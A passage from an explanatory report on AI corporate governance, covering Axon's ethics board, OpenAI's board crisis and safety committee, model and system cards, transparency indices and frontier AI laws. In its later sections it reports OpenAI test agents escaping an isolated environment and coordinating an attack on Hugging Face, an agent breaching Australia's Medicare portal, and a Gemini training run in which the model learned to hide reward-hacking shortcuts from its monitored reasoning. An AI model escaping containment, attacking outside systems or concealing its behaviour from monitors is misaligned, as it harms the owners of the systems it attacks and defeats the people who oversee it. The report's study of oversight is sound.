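Axon still had not met other conditions from 2019. It acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, although the board had called such disparities a "complete non-starter". Friedman said a pilot was a good idea in principle but this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and local legislators to debate the technology before police used it.

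The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had considered the plan in September and raised no objection. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. Her office warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission.

Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council but did not say what the council had advised. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the council supported the trial, opposed it or asked for changes.

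In April 2026 Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* named Corsight as the software's supplier, which Axon had declined to do, and reported that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. The commission's chair expected the police to publish a report before going further. That October, Axon (2026) announced its next body camera without mentioning face recognition, but advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and room for future AI features.

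### Which design choices would have mattered

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) divides the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities; its legal structure; its membership; how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company; and its resources. For each, it discusses how the options affect the board's ability to reduce risk. The list helps to separate what Axon's board lacked in 2022 from what it already had.

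More resources would probably have changed nothing. The board had staff, a year to deliberate and answers to its questions, and Axon had paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Different members would not have helped much either, since the existing ones had already voted against a far milder proposal. People from heavily policed communities might have improved the board's reasoning and legitimacy, but Axon could have ignored them too.

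The decision rule mattered most. If the board's vote had been binding, Axon could not have run the pilot, even under a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because eight of the twelve votes were against it.

A binding vote on the pilot would not have covered Smith's announcement, which was for a different use from the one the board had rejected. The board would also have needed the authority to approve any new use of a weapon before Axon announced it. Axon had promised discussion, and it could claim to have kept that promise by telling the members shortly before it went public, though they understandably disagreed.

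However, a company that fears a veto has a reason to show its board fewer ideas and to show them later. Axon told its board about ION at the planning stage, and the members had stressed in 2019 that early advice works best.

A weaker rule might have been enough in 2022, such as a commitment by Axon to publish the board's opinion alongside any announcement of a product the board had reviewed. Non-disclosure agreements kept the vote secret until Axon revealed the project, so Smith could present the drones without mentioning that his advisers had just voted against a pilot. Axon paused the project at about the time the public learned of the vote.

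A different legal structure would have made less difference to the drone announcement than to what followed. The old board disbanded soon after the resignations, and Axon designed its replacement. A board that was a separate legal entity, with its own funding and the right to appoint its members, could have filled the nine empty seats. If its contract with Axon had also guaranteed access to test results, it could have judged in 2025 whether the Edmonton trial met the conditions set in 2019.

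## OpenAI: a board with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive

A binding vote would have stopped Axon's pilot, and cases like it suggest that boards fail because they can only advise. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a test of that explanation because its board of directors had full legal authority over the company. In November 2023 the board used that authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later.

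OpenAI's board was a board of directors, not an ethics board, so it had the legal power to restrain the company. The directors' legal duty was to a public mission instead of to shareholders, which gave them a reason to use that power.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Elon Musk was its main early funder. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. OpenAI capped the investors' returns and promised the nonprofit anything above the cap.

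The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors chose their own successors and could replace the chief executive without asking investors, who could not remove directors. According to testimony that Lopatto and Field reported from a 2026 trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft supplied more than 90% of the early investment and some transactions required its approval, but it lacked a board majority.

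### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever testified at the trial that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

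- On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.
- Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors negotiated with him, but on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place.
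- By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.
- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

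### Why the board lost

Altman could return only because the directors agreed to it. Their legal power gave them a strong bargaining position. In exchange for their agreement, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and he and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats.

However, the directors did not control what the company needed to keep operating. Microsoft was ready to hire the staff and already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology, so the directors risked being left in charge of a company without employees. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The nonprofit could not have paid to keep the company running either. Even at the start of 2025, it had only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes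 Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The directors also depended on Altman for information. Toner has said they learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the allegation was true.

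Google's employees had pressured the company into ending a military contract and closing an advisory council. At OpenAI, employees used the same kind of pressure to defeat the board overseeing the company. Staff protest can strengthen a review but also overturn it, especially when the staff own shares.

A rival reading is that the directors had enough power but handled their case badly. They accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving an example, and they had not secured the support of the staff, Microsoft or even Murati. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, reached a similar view. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its authority but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct did not require dismissal and that the board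 fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Altman rejoined the board that month.

This was a commissioned review, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the evidence about Altman's conduct. The criticism of the directors' haste is easier to accept, because much of what they did was public. Toner says they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

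Both readings are partly true. With months of documented evidence, the directors might have kept Murati and Sutskever on their side, and perhaps much of the staff. But they would have won by persuasion, which advisory boards also rely on. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed other people's cooperation to make the dismissal last.

### A committee that can delay a release

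In May 2024 the new board created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024), and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee could now delay a release until it was satisfied.

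This is a much smaller power than dismissing the chief executive, and easier to use. A delay of a few weeks costs the company some money and embarrasses it, but it doesn't give hundreds of employees a reason to walk out.

The committee's use of this power is on the public record. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony from the transcript and calls it encouraging.

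Kolter spoke under oath, so his statement is better evidence of constraint than Microsoft's claim that its ethics committee's advice had cost it sales. But the coalition points out that the public still lacks details about when and why the committee used its power. Outsiders do not know which models the committee held back or for how long, so they cannot tell whether the company accepted expensive delays or only short ones.

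OpenAI also held back models later in 2026. In August it slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. Its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). These delays show that OpenAI will sometimes wait, but it cited its policy and its researchers' concerns, so we can't count either delay as a use of the committee's power.

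An incident in July 2026 showed a limit of that power. During tests of unreleased models, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

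A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees model development, so it could have asked about the tests, but only if somebody had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told it, but has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Kolter's testimony, but they work for the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise that work. OpenAI's outside assessors can appeal to the committee in a dispute, which gives it one source of information besides management. Even so, the committee depends on the company for most of what it knows, as the board did in 2023.

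### The agreement with California

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, rejected that plan, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with one of its opponents. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan, under which the for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. The directors of such a company normally decide how to weigh those interests, as The Fletcher School explains.

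OpenAI accepted stricter terms, which are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for oversight are these.

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N. This gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
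- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve the foundation alone.
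- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). The committee could already halt a release, but the agreement makes that power harder to take away. Previously, OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee without telling anyone. Now the foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, a San Francisco court can hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI now has a forum outside the company that can question its managers and take the company to court.

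The Not For Private Gain coalition's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security" decisions. A narrow definition could leave much of the company's conduct outside the committee's reach. OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. The foundation must tell the attorney general before it changes the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. It may also give up its Class N stock if its directors decide to.

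### The same people on two boards

The foundation's directors are supposed to control the company, but in the summer of 2026 all ten except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

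The overlap between the two boards should legally matter least on safety questions, where both must consider only the mission. But this rule is hard to enforce, because a director who votes against a delay can say that the model seemed safe, and nobody can easily prove that revenue was the real reason.

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who does not sit on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He then founded a nonprofit research organisation and later advised the US government on testing AI models.

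The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It says the appointment looks more like public relations than proactive governance because it came after the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

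The timing suggests that public pressure played a part, but Christiano is an odd choice for a company that wants a quiet board. He has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. If he resigned in protest, people would notice, as they did at Axon. But he cannot outvote the rest of the committee on his own, and if the three members who served with Kolter in 2025 are still on it, directors of the company fill three of its five seats.

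The Report Card is less reliable when it accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The word "safely" did disappear from the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax form (Fortune, 2026). But the memorandum preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the legally important text. The change in wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the directors from any duty.

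At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $167 billion, almost all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to more. It could now afford its own experts, lawyers and testers, which the board of 2023 could not. But its wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so its directors could reduce the value of the foundation's assets by halting an important model. They could remove this conflict of interest by selling the shares, since the foundation would still control the company's board through its Class N stock.

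### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's advisers on well-being

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI's structure with those of Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Kolter's testimony gives reason to doubt that they do so in every decision, though it is compatible with a general tendency.

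Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats, but that one of the four was vacant in early October 2026 and that the chief executive, whom the board supervises, can break ties. With that seat empty, the trust's directors had only three of the six votes. That month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Since the trust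 agreement is not public, outsiders cannot fully check the limits of the trust's power. Even with all four seats filled, the trust would face the problem OpenAI's board had in 2023, because staff could leave if it changed who runs the company.

Meta's Oversight Board has binding power over a narrow set of decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the board to hear appeals about whether particular posts should stay up, and pays for it through a separate trust. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. Each ruling places little burden on Meta, which probably helps explain why it agreed to obey them. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may refuse them but must reply publicly, which is more than Google or Axon promised their advisers. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and announced the end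 of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

OpenAI also has a purely advisory body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it announced in October 2025. The council has eight specialists in fields such as psychology and child development, and OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The company had already consulted many of them individually while designing parental controls for ChatGPT, so their advice had at least reached the people building a product. On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The council could advise on such a plan but, unlike Kolter's committee, had no power to delay it.

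## Model cards and system cards: companies describing their own models

Model cards and system cards are public, whereas boards and committees mostly work in private. But the company that built the model writes them and decides what goes into them, except where the law sets requirements.

The model card was largely the work of Google researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who presented it at a conference in January 2019, before their disputes with the company. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues pointed out that electronic components come with datasheets showing how they perform under different conditions. AI models came with very little such information, and people discovered systematic errors only after the models were in use. They proposed a one- or two-page document with nine parts.

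1. Model details: who built the model and when, which version it is, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against.
3. Factors: anything likely to change the model's performance, such as people's age or skin type, the camera or the lighting.
4. Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures.
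5. Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on.
6. Training data: the same details for the data the model learned from, where the developer can share them.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results, for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did to reduce them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

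The proposal lets companies keep some details secret. Developers do not have to reveal their training techniques, and they need to give only basic information about confidential training data.

### Why results are broken down by group

The most important part of the proposal is the breakdown of test results. A single accuracy figure is an average, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs and gets these results.

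| Group | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 12 | 2.7% |
| Younger men | 450 | 15 | 3.3% |
| Older women | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Older men | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The developer could truthfully advertise the detector as 95% accurate, although it is wrong about two in five older men. A breakdown by sex would barely show the problem, because the error rate is 7% for men and 3% for women. A breakdown by age gives 23% for older people, which combines a much lower rate for older women with a much higher one for older men. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results for combinations of characteristics too.

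"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends testing models on combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as on each group separately. This idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that because the company hired women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men who worked in its factories.

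The numbers in the table are invented, but the smile detector that Mitchell and colleagues documented had a similar weakness. When it classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their other example was software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that rates how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better.

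Users of Jigsaw's software had already noticed the problem, so a model card did not prompt the repair. Mitchell and colleagues argued that routine cards could help developers find such errors earlier. This is perhaps the best argument for model cards, because a developer has to run the tests to fill in the table.

### How a document could change conduct

Otherwise, a card can affect a company only through its readers. Mitchell and colleagues expected buyers to compare cards and choose the most suitable model, which would reward developers who tested their models well. They wanted developers to use public test data so other researchers could check the results. They also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

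A warning on a model card often constrains the developer's customers more than the developer. Jigsaw states in the card for its software that the software is not meant for moderating comments without human involvement. If a website used it to delete someone's comments automatically, that person could cite the warning, but their complaint would be against the website, not Jigsaw.

The researchers also did not intend the card to decide whether a company should release a model. They assumed the developer would release the model "after careful review has determined" that the likely benefits outweighed the risks, so some other process had to make that decision. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such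 as outside audits.

### What developers write and what they leave out

Hugging Face encourages developers to add a card to each model they share on its platform. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the platform on 1 October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

In the 32,111 cards, developers explained how they had built a model much more often than how it might fail. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Even when developers reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without a breakdown by group.

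Only 2% of the cards covered environmental impact, and a software tool had automatically written about 85% of those sections. Developers may document more when it takes them no effort.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. To account for general shifts in traffic, they subtracted the change in downloads for the comparison group from the change for the models with new cards.

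The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while the comparison group did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain the difference.

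Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that model cards improve anyone's conduct. An honest card should sometimes discourage people from using a model, and the experiment did not measure whether users chose more suitable models.

Cards have since become almost universal among popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about 75% had some safety information, but much of this was too vague to use. A developer might write that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how it had tested for this or what it had found.

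The popularity of these 500 models did not predict how much their developers wrote about safety and governance. Who the developer was mattered more. Meta and Google, for example, wrote more than the Chinese company Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Chae and colleagues found no sign in the download numbers that users were rewarding good documentation, which counts against the theory that buyers will discipline developers.

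Smaller studies also found uneven coverage of risks. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej compared ten cards with published AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the model's data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using it. The developers paid much less attention to fairness and users' autonomy.

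Documentation is far worse across the platform as a whole. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that model card information was on average about 20% complete in automatically generated inventories of 97,940 models. Some of the missing information may exist in a form that software cannot easily find. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang counted 97 different headings for usage information in a sample of 100 cards. This inconsistency also makes the information hard to find for buyers who want to compare models.

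### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Most models on Hugging Face come from people or firms with little influence, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index concentrates on major companies. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can build products on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compiled the index, which consists of 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In the December 2025 edition, 34 questions concerned the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

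*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven had submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, made many others stricter, added 55 new ones and changed the list of companies.

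There is better evidence that companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also withheld information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

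Companies were much more open about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because good capability results attract customers, while disclosing a risk may help someone sue.

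A company can also write a lot about its model without answering the questions asked. The first 29 questions in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* cover training data, computing power and environmental impact. OpenAI received one point on these questions for its o3 model, because it named its web crawler and explained how websites could block it. OpenAI also wrote that its data processing included "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", but the scorers gave no credit for this because it did not describe the methods.

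IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, so commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse than companies suggest. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do.

A transparency score depends heavily on the questions, and it does not measure safety or honesty. xAI scored about 80% in a study by Mamirov and colleagues but 14 out of 100 in the index. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks for information about safety tests and critical risks and much less for information about resources. They also covered different models and used AI programs to do the marking. Neither team could check whether a company's statements about its private tests were true.

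Still, the index has had some influence. In 2024, companies each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions in the reports they prepared for it. In Bovens's terms, the researchers created a small forum. But the only consequence companies faced was a low score, and they could refuse to take part, as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia did in 2025.

### System cards, and releases without them

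A model is only part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with an interface, filters and connections to other tools. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. A system card is supposed to cover the whole product.

System cards have no standard format. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how features such as Facebook's feed work. OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards, while Google calls its documents model cards and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes".

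The best of these reports are far more informative than the two-page card of 2019. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered biological risks, cybersecurity and deception. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 included studies of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Some system cards also quote outside testers' results.

Developers have usually decided whether and when to publish model cards and system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, but people were already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model did not need its own because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

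Both companies relied on a label they had applied themselves. Google's late card could still help customers who had not yet chosen a model, but it came too late for anyone outside the company to object before the release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish.

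### Who chooses the tests and the thresholds

Developers also choose which dangers to test for. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five leading models and found that each company emphasised different things. For example, Meta wrote about Llama 4's environmental footprint and safeguards, while xAI wrote about whether Grok 4.1 refused harmful requests. Readers cannot work out which model is safer from documents that cover different subjects, though each subject may be a reasonable one.

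Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data. A model trained on the test questions may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Companies also need to set a threshold for test results, meaning the level of danger at which they will add safeguards or hold the model back. Seven of the 13 companies published theirs. These thresholds can constrain a company. OpenAI, for example, cited its own when it slowed the development of Astra in August 2026. But a company can also rewrite its thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It also wrote that it might relax its requirements if a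 competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

System cards usually accompany a public release, which may come long after a company's own staff have begun using the model. A card published at release could not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face, for example. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue that developers should also provide evidence about the models they use internally, including what those models do and which safeguards apply.

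### Harm and error after the tests

A system card describes what the developer knew when writing it. Some of the most important information emerges later, and the developer may be the first to learn it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June.

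Publishing the cases was better than hiding them, and other developers can learn from them. But the owner of a breached computer system needs to know quickly, to find out what the intruder saw and close the gap. Even a detailed report is of little use for that three months later.

Google provided a better example that October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Google disclosed that one training run included a penalty for taking shortcuts, and that it had accidentally applied this penalty to the written reasoning.

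The model became harder to monitor under the penalty. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only its written reasoning would have thought it had improved.

This counts against the prediction that companies are unlikely to publish findings contrary to their interests. Google admitted a mistake and gave figures that other developers can use to avoid repeating it. But the admission did Google little harm. Google presented the episode as a reason for its existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and it did not have to withdraw a product. Nobody outside Google knows whether it has made worse mistakes and kept them private.

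### When the documents bind

Most of these disclosures began as voluntary. California made some of them compulsory for the largest developers with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 as well.

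The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card.

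SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Breaking the framework is itself a violation, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company writes it into the framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they claim.

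New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets those duties.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
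|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public framework, and a public report with each frontier model | Similar to California's | Framework and model report for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
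| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European penalties are likely to worry a large company. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue that brings a developer under California's strictest rules, and the biggest developers earn far more than that. In the EU, a company can also face the higher fine for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information. However, the public sees less of what European officials receive, because the code requires companies to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

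These laws are also much narrower than the original idea of a model card. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to report how often its model fails for older men or Black women. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI agent can break into a computer system without causing harm on that scale. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, saw this as a mistake.

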